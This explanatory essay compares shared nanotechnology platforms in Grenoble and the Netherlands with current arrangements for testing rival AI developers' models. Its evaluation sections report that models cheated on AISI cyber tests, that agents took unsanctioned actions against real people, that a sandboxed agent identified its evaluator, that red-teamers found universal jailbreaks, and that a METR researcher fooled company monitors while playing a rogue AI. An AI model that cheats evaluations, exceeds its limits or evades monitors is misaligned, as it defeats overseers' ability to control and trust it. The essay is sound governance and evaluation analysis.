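# Shared technology platforms and shared AI testing facilities: what research on industrial clusters predicts about governance

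## Clusters, technology platforms and AI testing: the basic ideas

Nanotechnology deals with structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in at least one dimension. Work at that scale needs cleanrooms (laboratories with almost dust-free air) and instruments that few organisations can afford alone, so universities, public institutes and companies often share them. Companies that develop advanced AI models have a similar problem. They need to know what a new model can do and whether its safeguards work, and testing either well takes money, time and rare skills. Could competing AI developers share a test facility under the kind of arrangement that many organisations use to share a cleanroom?

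A shared AI testing facility would have staff, computers, test environments and rules for testing models from several competing developers. Government institutes already do some of this work. Research on industrial clusters and shared laboratories is relevant to how a more complete facility might run, but it covers chipmakers, universities and start-ups, so any conclusions about AI are inferences.

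### Why firms gather in one place

A cluster is a geographic concentration of firms, research bodies and suppliers working in related fields. Agglomeration is the process by which such activities gather in one place, and economists also use the word for the resulting advantages. Duranton and Kerr (2015), in *The Logic of Agglomeration*, trace the usual explanation to the economist Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890. Firms near one another deal easily with suppliers and customers, hire from one pool of skilled workers, and learn from each other. Their example is Hollywood, where studios compete for the same worldwide audience but benefit from being in one city. Actors and parts match more closely, law firms specialise in entertainment, and schools train people for film trades.

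Economists call this learning a spillover, meaning knowledge or benefit that passes from one firm to another without full payment and without anyone having to agree to it. Duranton and Kerr describe research on the Californian computer industry, where many small firms race to find the best design and the winner then grows quickly by hiring the losers' employees. This may speed up innovation in the region as a whole, but the losing firms never chose to share anything. For an AI developer with an unreleased model in a shared test facility, such a spillover would be a leak.

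Economists cannot yet tell how much of a cluster's success comes from spillovers and how much from suppliers and labour. The difference matters because rival developers would want the benefits of shared suppliers and labour without the spillovers. Many studies have shown that wages and productivity rise with the size of a city, but Duranton and Kerr concede that very little evidence separates the mechanisms behind the rise.

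Gathering in one place also has drawbacks. In Duranton and Kerr's model, N is a city's population, w(N) is the wage its workers earn, and H(N) is the cost of living there. Wages and the cost of living both rise with N. The net benefit, w(N) − H(N), rises at first, then falls as the effects of higher rents and congestion exceed the gains in productivity. Cities commonly grow past the size at which the net benefit is greatest. The model does not cover laboratories, but a shared laboratory might also grow too large if it kept admitting users after the delays each newcomer caused outweighed the benefits they brought.

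People don't always need to be near each other to share knowledge. *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters* reports that 80.7% of US inventors work for firms that also have inventors in other clusters, so what an inventor learns locally can reach distant colleagues by email or video call.

Closeness does not produce cooperation by itself. Hubert (2017), in *Sharing Instrumentation and Valuing Experimental Activities*, followed two shared instrument facilities on one French research campus as their managers tried to merge them. One belonged to an engineering institute, the other to the CEA, a national laboratory with some military and nuclear work. The managers began cautiously, with a single common technique, Raman spectroscopy, which identifies materials by the way they scatter light. The CEA moved one instrument and one engineer into the institute's building, partly to spare users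 its own security procedures. The plan still met "strong resistance", although the two organisations were not commercial rivals. Most of the institute's technicians and engineers opposed a merger because they feared it would worsen their working conditions, while CEA staff worried that outsiders would limit their own access to their rarest machines. In 2007 the managers still thought a full merger premature. This is a single case, based on twenty days of observation and twenty interviews.

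### What a technology platform is

The two facilities in Hubert's study were technology platforms. In *Technological Agglomeration and the Emergence of Clusters and Networks in Nanotechnology*, Robinson, Rip and Mangematin (2007) developed the idea from two cases, the MESA+ institute with its Dutch partners and the Minatec centre in Grenoble. They define a technology platform as a set of instruments, and the skills to run them, that supports many lines of research and development. They put the price of a platform for extreme ultraviolet lithography, a method of printing the finest circuits on chips, at around $40 million.

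A platform differs from a collection of machines in two ways. First, it is partly independent of the team that built it, because other people recognise its value and use it for their own purposes. Second, it both enables and constrains later work. A laboratory that has bought electron-beam equipment and trained people to use it can take on a range of new projects, but only those that suit the equipment, and its next purchase will probably build on the last. Robinson and colleagues found that Grenoble concentrated on nano-electronics and Twente on materials and sensors, each in line with what it already had.

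From this they derive the idea of technological agglomeration, in which different scientific and technical fields are located together around coordinated technology platforms. They suggest this is probably a precondition for a strong nanotechnology cluster. But their work is an exploratory note on two cases, and they say the claim needs further checking.

AI companies often use the word "platform" in another sense, that of a product platform. This is a base with standard interfaces, such as an operating system, on which other firms build compatible products. An AI model that outside programmers can build into their own applications is a product platform. A technology platform is used earlier, in research and development. It is meant to make new work possible, and its users take away the results as publications, patents or the know-how of a new company. A shared evaluation facility would be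 a technology platform, with test results as its output.

A technology platform also differs from a single large instrument. Hubert contrasts it with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which supports one research community. A platform collects medium-sized, general-purpose instruments for users from many disciplines, and it can be spread over several places. Its managers can replace a lithography machine with one that deposits thin films without changing the platform's mission. That flexibility would suit AI testing, where tests need frequent replacement.

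The shared resource does not have to be physical. *Collaborative Platforms for Emerging Technology*, a study for the OECD by Winickoff, Kreiling and colleagues (2021), examined 33 cases in genomics, advanced materials and engineering biology, including arrangements around digital as well as material resources. It treats what members share as a common pool resource, economists' term for something that many people can use and one person's use can deplete. Cleanroom time fits this definition exactly, but software mostly does not, because one person's use rarely leaves less for others.

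### What an AI evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The testers decide which ability to test, write tasks that require it, give the model a set of tools and a computing budget, run it on each task several times, and score the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's computer security suite contains 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each task, the model has to break into a program or system and retrieve hidden text.

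AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build for a model to attack. The hardest, Zero Energy, is modelled on a well-protected company. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in without help when the designers have not planted one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a misconfiguration gave them more initial access than the testers intended.

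A success of this sort is strong evidence of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it a lower bound because the model can certainly do at least what it has done, although the result may not transfer to other settings. A failure is weaker evidence, since a bigger budget or better tools might have changed the outcome.

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. An evaluation usually sets every model the same tasks, whereas red-teamers adapt to each system and keep trying, so their results can be expressed as the effort they needed. In December 2025 a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported how long AISI's red-teamers had taken to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's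 safeguards. They had found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

One reason to share tests is that common tests make results comparable. The US Department of Energy presents its Mjölnir testbed as a place where electricity companies and their suppliers can see which models best resist the same attacks.

### Which inputs resemble cleanroom equipment

A shared AI testing facility for rival developers would pool expert staff, computing power, test environments, secret tests and secure access to the models. Cleanroom equipment is worth sharing because it is expensive, takes skill to run and can be reused. The inputs to AI testing have these properties to very different degrees.

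| Input | Costly | Depends on skill | Reusable | Main difference from cleanroom equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Computing power | Depends on the test | Partly | Yes | Users can rent it elsewhere |
| Test environments and software | Yes, to build | Yes | Until models outgrow them | A copy costs almost nothing |
| Secret tests | Yes, to write | Yes | Only while secret | Exposure destroys their value |
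| Secure access to models | Mainly in security and trust | Yes | No, each model needs new access | The user owns it |

AI testing facilities most resemble technology platforms in their need for skilled staff. Robinson and colleagues count training people as part of the investment in a nanotechnology platform, and AISI reported in 2024 that its first evaluation suites had taken thousands of hours of work. AISI still needed help from outside security firms. Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped with its advanced capture-the-flag tasks, and SpecterOps helped with Zero Energy. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so skilled staff are also needed after a run to check how a model reached its score.

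The most expensive part of AI testing appears to be the skilled labour needed before the first run, rather than computing power, the more obvious equivalent of a $40 million machine. Computing power does affect results. AISI plotted models' progress through a simulated 32-step attack against the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model could use. Models were still getting further at limits of up to 100 million tokens, so a tester who sets the limit too low will underrate a model. But the computing cost can be modest. Constantin gives the median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy as $168, so a dozen runs at that price come to about $2,000. The range itself took five months to design, build and secure.

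That labour produces largely software, which is less comparable to a cleanroom because each team can have its own copy and alter it freely. Two teams cannot use one electron microscope at once, and Hubert notes that quarrels can follow when one user wants to modify a shared instrument that others rely on. AISI made Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, public in 2024 and released more of its research software in June 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes national institutes demonstrating such tools to one another. A developer that needs only the tools can download them and does not need a shared facility.

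If a developer obtains the test questions, it can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score may then reflect memory rather than ability. A sequestered test is one whose contents the testers keep from developers for this reason. Cleanroom equipment doesn't have this problem, since a microscope works just as well after a hundred people have studied its design. Even an honest test run carries some risk, because the model has to be given the questions, and if it runs on its developer's computers, the developer may be able to read them too. The strongest technical reason for a shared facility is that somebody other than the developers has to hold the tests.

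Tests can also become obsolete without being leaked, sometimes on first use, which is rare for laboratory instruments. The Zero Energy range was new when the two Astra models solved it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Evaluators can still use it to rank strong models by speed (GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, GPT-6 Astra 42.6), but they can no longer use it to find the limits of those models' ability.

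Test environments must also contain the AI agents they test. Cleanrooms offer little guidance on this, because a silicon wafer may contaminate a machine but does not act. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a security challenge that the institute ran 122 times with access to the open internet. In 10 of those runs, the AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it changed before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. Agents can also learn about the place that tests them. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent inside a sealed-off part of its research system, and the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of an operator and a timeline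 of some of its research. For these reasons, Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), defines a testing harness to include controls and monitoring as well as the tools and infrastructure that run the test. A facility that holds several rivals' models would need containment at least as good. Organisations do pool this kind of costly, skilled and reusable work.

Secure access to the models is the input least like laboratory equipment. For Zero Energy, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off from 10 to 13 November 2026. Only the developer can supply such a version. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand one and depends on the companies' goodwill. A start-up that wants to make chips in Twente has to ask the laboratory for time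 on its machines, whereas in AI testing the laboratory has to ask the developer for access to the model.

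## How competing AI developers share testing today

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers let some of the same outside testers examine their models. They do so voluntarily, and each company usually has its own agreement with the testers. The testers work mostly for governments and non-profits.

### The 2023 proposal for a consortium

Few such testers existed in 2023. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, listed six outside organisations publicly known to evaluate advanced models for risks to society at large. They could name partners for only two. One of these, the Alignment Research Center, worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its evaluation team later became METR, a non-profit that now tests models from most of the leading developers.

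Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw a coordination problem. Developers, evaluators and regulators had to deal with one another separately, and evaluators put their effort in the wrong places and had trouble sharing what they learned. If five developers each negotiate separately with six evaluators, they need 30 agreements, but if all of them deal with one intermediary, they need only 11.

The proposed intermediary was an international consortium of developers and evaluators. It would decide which evaluations mattered most, delegate them to accredited evaluators, and help coordinate the response when a test revealed a serious risk.

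No such body exists. The closest in breadth is the AI Consortium of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) counted more than 290 member organisations. But the consortium's purpose is to develop better ways of measuring AI, a narrower job than deciding who tests which model. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh still put coordinated evaluations with comparable results first on their list of joint tasks for governments and companies.

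### Government evaluators

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a publicly funded part of NIST. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

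The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. According to the March presentation, under agreements of this kind CAISI shares its results confidentially to help improve safeguards, and the developer waives the terms of service that would otherwise forbid attempts to jailbreak its model.

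In effect, the companies share access to the government's experts. CAISI leads a taskforce, TRAINS, that brings in specialists from bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and it can test in classified settings. A company would struggle to hire people with that knowledge. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives this as the company's reason for working with governments on national security tests. Microsoft and CAISI also plan to develop test methods and datasets together.

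CAISI does this on only $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Its annual budget is a quarter of the price of the lithography platform Robinson and colleagues described. The centre recently changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research.

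The US government has set up a second route, which covers only cyber abilities. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, calls for classified tests and a classified threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, the government asks a participating developer for up to 30 days' access to it before the developer first releases it to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders know little about how the scheme works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that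 the administration then declined to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them.

In the UK, AISI does similar work at public expense. The UK and US governments have sometimes tested a model together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes one such test, of a system that OpenAI released in December 2024.

AISI depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that neither company was expected to give the institute its newest model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. OpenAI's interruption was short, as it supplied GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. Even a short interruption matters, because if developers can choose which models an institute tests, its results may leave out the models that a customer or regulator most wants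 to compare.

Governments also pool their testing methods. Ten members, including the United States, the UK, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. The UK is coordinating it in 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check records of the runs for faults. They have not agreed on how much to publish when a detailed method could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Developers join some of the network's discussions, but they keep their models and make their own arrangements with the national institutes.

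### METR's assessment of four rivals

In February and March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) ran the broadest test of rival AI companies by a single independent body. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them.

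METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its researchers used that access. They ran six benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure, and studied incidents that the companies had reported to them privately. One researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to get past the monitors this way.

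The main question was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. The finding covers the four companies as a group, so the public learns about a shared danger but not how the companies compare. METR argues that repeated assessments of whole companies would reveal more about this danger than the usual practice of assessing one model when it goes on sale.

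METR gets most of its income from donations. By its own account, it has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies give it large amounts of free use of their models. AISI is one of its funders, so one shared evaluator partly funds another.

The developers still control much of the information that leaves their companies. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of Anthropic alone, lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions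 and disclose that the redactions had affected them, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning.

### A common set of secret tests

CAISI, AISI and METR each send experts to examine a model closely. A cheaper way to share testing is to keep one set of tests in a secure place and run many models on it. Another part of NIST began doing this in July 2026 through its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme.

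NIST (2026) calls itself a "neutral 3rd party" in the programme's road map. This makes it a neutral operator, a body that runs a shared facility and does not compete with its users. The programme has separate tracks for data providers and model providers. Data providers contribute an original dataset, which NIST keeps sequestered, and a task to perform on it. In return, they learn how well leading models do on that task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it scores against others on the same data.

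The first three tasks all involve analysing images, and cover quantum dots (semiconductor structures a few nanometres across), genomics, and public-safety events in video. A developer risks less on these tasks than in a test of whether its model can help build a weapon, because a poor score on quantum dots is unlikely to alarm a regulator.

Taking part is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. NIST supplies the infrastructure and tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It protects submitted models and data as controlled unclassified information, the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not secret. It posts the scores on a public leaderboard, whereas CAISI, also part of NIST, keeps its results confidential.

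AITE is still very small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests over four phases. NIST warns in *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The non-profit MLCommons also offers shared tests. Its AILuminate benchmarks cover safety and security, and Microsoft contributes to them.

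### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models without a third party, and both published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the connection that outside programmers use, and compared them with four of its own models (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The exercise covered only models already on the market, so neither company had to hand over an unreleased one.

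The Claude models and OpenAI's o3 all earned perfect scores on tests of whether a model could keep a password hidden from a persistent user. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to catch a model inventing facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered more often and made more mistakes.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tested the safety of each other's AI models, which Anthropic's summary on its *Alignment Science Blog* calls "simultaneous alignment assessments". The companies looked for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI found it useful that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing, lay outside the areas it normally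 tested, since a rival may think of failures that a company's own staff have missed.

These tests were a poor way to compare the models' safety, and OpenAI warned against using them for that. Each company knew its own models better and had fuller access to them. One of OpenAI's tests also replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed to attack particular OpenAI models. Claude did well on it, but red-teamers targeting Claude might have found different weaknesses. A neutral operator could avoid this bias by putting equal effort into attacking each model.

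Mutual testing also did not resolve the two companies' commercial disputes. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. OpenAI's report recommends more standard testing software for future exercises and names CAISI and AISI as bodies that could help provide it.

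### The industry's own forum

Developers can also share what they know about testing while keeping their models and results to themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it.

The Frontier Model Forum mainly produces guidance. Its *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026, on subjects such as types of safety evaluation, risk thresholds and third-party assessment. Judging by their titles, none reports a test of a member's model. The members also signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and the Forum announces grants from an AI Safety Fund for outside research.

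Three of its members now want a body with more authority. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is imperfect because FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

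### Five ways of sharing

These arrangements fall into four classes, according to what the developers share. In a fifth class, the co-located facility, several rivals' models would be tested in one place.

| Class | Arrangement | Who runs it and who pays | What is pooled | What stays with each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluator | CAISI and AISI | The US and UK governments | Expert testers, tests and government knowledge | The decision whether to submit a model |
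| Common evaluator | METR's 2026 pilot | METR, mostly from donations, with free use of models | Testers, methods and reports of incidents | Internal models and most confidential details |
| Common test set | AITE | NIST, at public expense | Secret data, scoring and a leaderboard | The way it built and trained its model |
| Mutual testing | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The two companies | In-house tests and their results | Unreleased models |
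| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Guidance, warnings and research grants | Models, tests and test results |
| Co-located facility | None of these | | | |

The international network of institutes sits outside this scheme, because its members are governments and it tests no company's models on a regular basis.

Some of the arrangements have one feature of a co-located facility. CAISI can test models in classified settings, but under a separate agreement with each company. METR put a researcher inside Anthropic's offices or systems for several weeks, but this created no facility that the other three companies could share. AITE works most like the technology platforms in nanotechnology, with a neutral operator, common infrastructure and a queue of users. However, its first tasks measure how well models interpret images. Tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards,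 where rivals have most to hide, still take place one developer at a time.

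## How the MESA+ and Minatec platforms were set up

Around 2000, two laboratory directors needed money and partners for shared facilities that did not exist yet. Jean Therme was planning Minatec in Grenoble, and David Reinhoudt, at MESA+ in Twente, wanted a national network of shared nanotechnology laboratories. Anyone who wants to test several rivals' AI models in one place will also need money and partners before the facility exists.

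Robinson and colleagues reconstructed how both men set up the platforms. They read funding proposals, consortium agreements and websites, gathered data on publications and patents, interviewed the main participants, and listed the firms and universities in each cluster. They call the result a first analysis. Two of the three authors worked at the University of Twente, the home of MESA+, and the third worked in Grenoble. This probably made it easier to get documents and interviews, but it also meant they were studying organisations close to their own workplaces.

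### Grenoble: twenty years of sharing before Minatec

In the early 1980s, three partners in Grenoble formed an alliance to design and produce chips on 100-millimetre silicon wafers. They were LETI, a semi-public institute for applied microelectronics that belongs to the CEA; Thomson Semiconductor, then a leading French chipmaker; and the city's universities. They built shared cleanrooms for research and put the production lines nearby so that know-how could pass easily between research and production.

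France Telecom's research centre joined in the 1990s, and the partners built larger laboratories for silicon, optical electronics and cryptography. They agreed to share access to the platforms and wrote rules for managing intellectual property, dividing the running costs, and planning when to replace old equipment and buy new. Start-ups such as Soitec developed their technology on these machines. The partners therefore had well over a decade of practice in sharing before anyone proposed Minatec. AI testing has no comparable history, since CAISI's agreements with developers are recent and each covers a single company.

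Therme had the idea for Minatec in 1999, when he was director of LETI. According to MINATEC's own history, he gave more than a hundred presentations over the next three years. He won the support of the CEA in Grenoble, the Grenoble Institute of Technology and local governments, and raised the €150 million he needed to start building.

*A campus for technological innovation* (Guibert, 2010) is an insider's account of Minatec. Guibert worked on the project from its launch and became Minatec's director in 2008. The CEA had a strong reason to pursue the project. Its funding for work outside defence and nuclear energy was falling, and its Grenoble site did no work in either of those protected areas, so the site needed to attract other money. The project also had unusual advantages, because the CEA owned the land around the site and two of Grenoble's last three mayors had been CEA engineers.

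Robinson and colleagues list four "pillars" of Therme's case, all already in place: a chain of research organisations from universities to industry, a large campus that trained engineers, a dense network of technology firms, and the existing platforms. The new building had 20,000 square metres, and its architects placed the platforms centrally so that basic and applied researchers would work close together. Much of the equipment came from local research groups and firms that had chosen to share it. Robinson and colleagues expected that moving these machines and their staff out of their home institutions would "not be easy". Hubert found resistance among technicians elsewhere in France, which suggests why.

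The council of the Isère département supervised the construction and then handed the buildings over to the institutions. In return, Guibert says, it asked the CEA to help develop research elsewhere in the region, so the CEA helped create a solar energy institute in Chambéry and an optics centre in Saint-Étienne.

Guibert describes Minatec as a site, a trademark and an agreement signed by every organisation there. The agreement provides for a director and a steering committee. Minatec is not a legal entity, and each organisation signs its own contracts and registers its own patents. The CEA is the main operator, and the others agreed to work in a similar way. This loose structure may be enough when users own their samples and take them home. An AI facility that held unreleased models would probably need a single body that could sign contracts and take responsibility for a leak.

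### The Netherlands: a plan that grew as it gained support

Reinhoudt also inherited a working laboratory. According to the University of Twente's *History*, the university announced a laboratory for sensors and actuators (devices that turn signals into movement) in 1981 and opened it in 1984 with 280 square metres. The MESA institute followed in 1990 under its first director, Jan Fluitman. Reinhoudt took over in January 1999, and MESA became MESA+ that year when a group working on electronics, optics and materials joined. Robinson and colleagues attribute much of this gradual merging to the equipment, because groups in different fields could use and extend the same platforms.

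MESA+ rented its facilities to companies, many of them spin-offs based on the University of Twente's research. In its fiftieth-anniversary history, the university credits this commercial success with making MESA+ the centre of NanoNed, a national research consortium that the Dutch government funded from natural gas income.

NanoNed grew out of a smaller plan, the "Masterplan Nanotechnology" of 2000, which aimed to strengthen three university centres in Twente, Groningen and Delft. It would do this partly through a NanoLab, a set of technology platforms spread over the three places. To win the funding, the founders had to let others in. TNO, the national organisation for applied research, joined through its division in Delft. Four more universities followed, because without them the original three would have faced accusations of preferential treatment. Philips, the electronics company, eventually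 joined too.

In *The role of regional institutional entrepreneurs in the emergence of clusters*, Mangematin, Rip and colleagues (2005) conclude from this that founders try to create momentum and, once they succeed, have to follow it. Reinhoudt, for example, set out to link Twente with two other centres and ended up with a broad national consortium.

NanoLab remained at the core of the plan and was to receive about 35% of the consortium's resources. By the end of 2005, it had invested 20% of its €90 million budget. MESA+, Philips, TNO and the centres in Delft and Groningen each had a seat on its board, which decided what to buy and what to charge.

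### Giving each competitor a speciality

The Dutch centres were all seeking public money for similar work, so they "might see themselves in outright competition", as Robinson and colleagues put it. In response, the founders gave each centre its own field, with large research programmes that cut across the centres. The consortium's 2003 funding proposal divided the equipment as follows.

| Centre | Speciality in NanoLab |
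|---|---|
| MESA+, Twente | Nanofabrication, especially of complex materials and devices |
| MSC+ and Biomade, Groningen | Electronics built from molecules, including biological ones |
| DIMES, Delft | Nanofabrication for many kinds of user, with high-resolution electron-beam lithography |
| TNO, Delft | Lithography, and instruments for mass-producing chips |

A centre with a recognised speciality has a claim to the best equipment in that field and less need to compete for equipment in the others, because it can use its partners' machines. The division was easy to accept because it largely followed what each centre already did well. The centres' roles still overlapped, and some of the overlap was deliberate. The proposal describes MESA+ as the future Dutch hub for nanofabrication but also includes plans for a general nanofabrication facility in Delft, and two of the four specialities include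 lithography.

The specialities did not end the rivalry. Robinson and colleagues report continuing tensions among the university groups and with Philips, which kept promoting its own plan for a high-tech region linking Eindhoven, Leuven in Belgium and Aachen in Germany.

The Dutch competitors owned the laboratories, so their counterparts in AI are the evaluators. AISI could concentrate on simulated networks for cyber tests, CAISI on tests that need classified knowledge, and METR on whether companies could lose control of their AI agents. All three already lean this way, and a formal division might keep them from building the same tests twice. Specialising could reduce competition among the evaluators, but not among the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell general-purpose models to the same customers, and none of them would give up coding or science to make joint testing easier.

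### How a promised laboratory gathers support

Robinson and colleagues use the two histories to explain why shared equipment is concentrated in certain places. A new platform needs skilled operators, so it makes sense to build it where they already work. Because the platform serves many purposes, it attracts researchers and firms from several fields. Their projects and fees help justify the next platform, which can attract more users.

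Such a cycle can run slowly by itself, as it did in Twente in the 1980s, but an institutional entrepreneur can speed it up. This is a person who gathers money, allies and rules to create a new institution. The term goes back to work by the sociologist Paul DiMaggio in 1988, and *Institutional entrepreneurship* describes later researchers as following his early lead.

Therme and Reinhoudt won support and settled who would do what before the new facilities existed. Robinson and colleagues say this gave Minatec and NanoLab a "virtual presence". Once a university or ministry expects a laboratory to exist, it starts planning around the laboratory, and those plans make the project more believable to the next partner.

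The order in which the founders sought support also mattered. Mangematin and colleagues found that the founders of both platforms first mobilised European support, then used it to convince local and national bodies. They met resistance within their own institutions only later, when the changes began to disrupt established arrangements.

A doctoral thesis on Grenoble, *The Institutional Entrepreneur's Leverage Tools*, examines the early phase more closely, partly by analysing PowerPoint presentations. It finds that the campaign was aimed at audiences outside the centre and had its own organisation to produce and spread a standard account of the project. The hundred presentations therefore seem to have depended more on organised work than on one man's stamina. The project then went through a series of tests, and each one it passed strengthened the account.

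### How far the two cases support the theory

The evidence is much better on how the founders won support than on whether platforms create clusters. In the abstract of a 2006 working paper, Robinson and colleagues called technology platforms and their co-location a prerequisite for nanotechnology research. They were more cautious in the published article a year later, where they added "probably" and called for further checking.

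The choice of cases is one reason for caution. Robinson and colleagues picked Grenoble and the Netherlands because they were among the world's 20 to 30 most visible concentrations of nanotechnology. *How is a regional technology cluster created* points out that clusters fail to emerge in many countries, and that very few science parks have become well known. A study of two successes cannot rule out that some of the failures also had good shared equipment and an energetic director.

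Guibert describes a partly contrasting case, the plateau de Saclay, south of Paris, which has many research centres and universities. He says that each institution there wants new infrastructure near its own buildings, nobody leads them, and they decide by a consensus that is "often weak". This fits the idea that a founder matters, but it is Guibert's opinion, and he ran a competing site.

The evidence that platforms attract users is also thin. The study's best example from Grenoble is Schneider Electric, which set up a research centre there to benefit from the infrastructure and from spillovers. But Schneider was already in the city, having owned Merlin Gerin, an old Grenoble company, since 1992. In Twente the main company users were spin-offs that had started inside the university. Industry may have drawn the platforms to Grenoble as much as the platforms drew industry. At about the time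 Minatec opened, Therme counted 15,000 jobs in microelectronics around the city and another 10,000 in software.

The study also ended too early to judge results. Minatec was only just moving into its building, and NanoLab still had most of its budget to spend.

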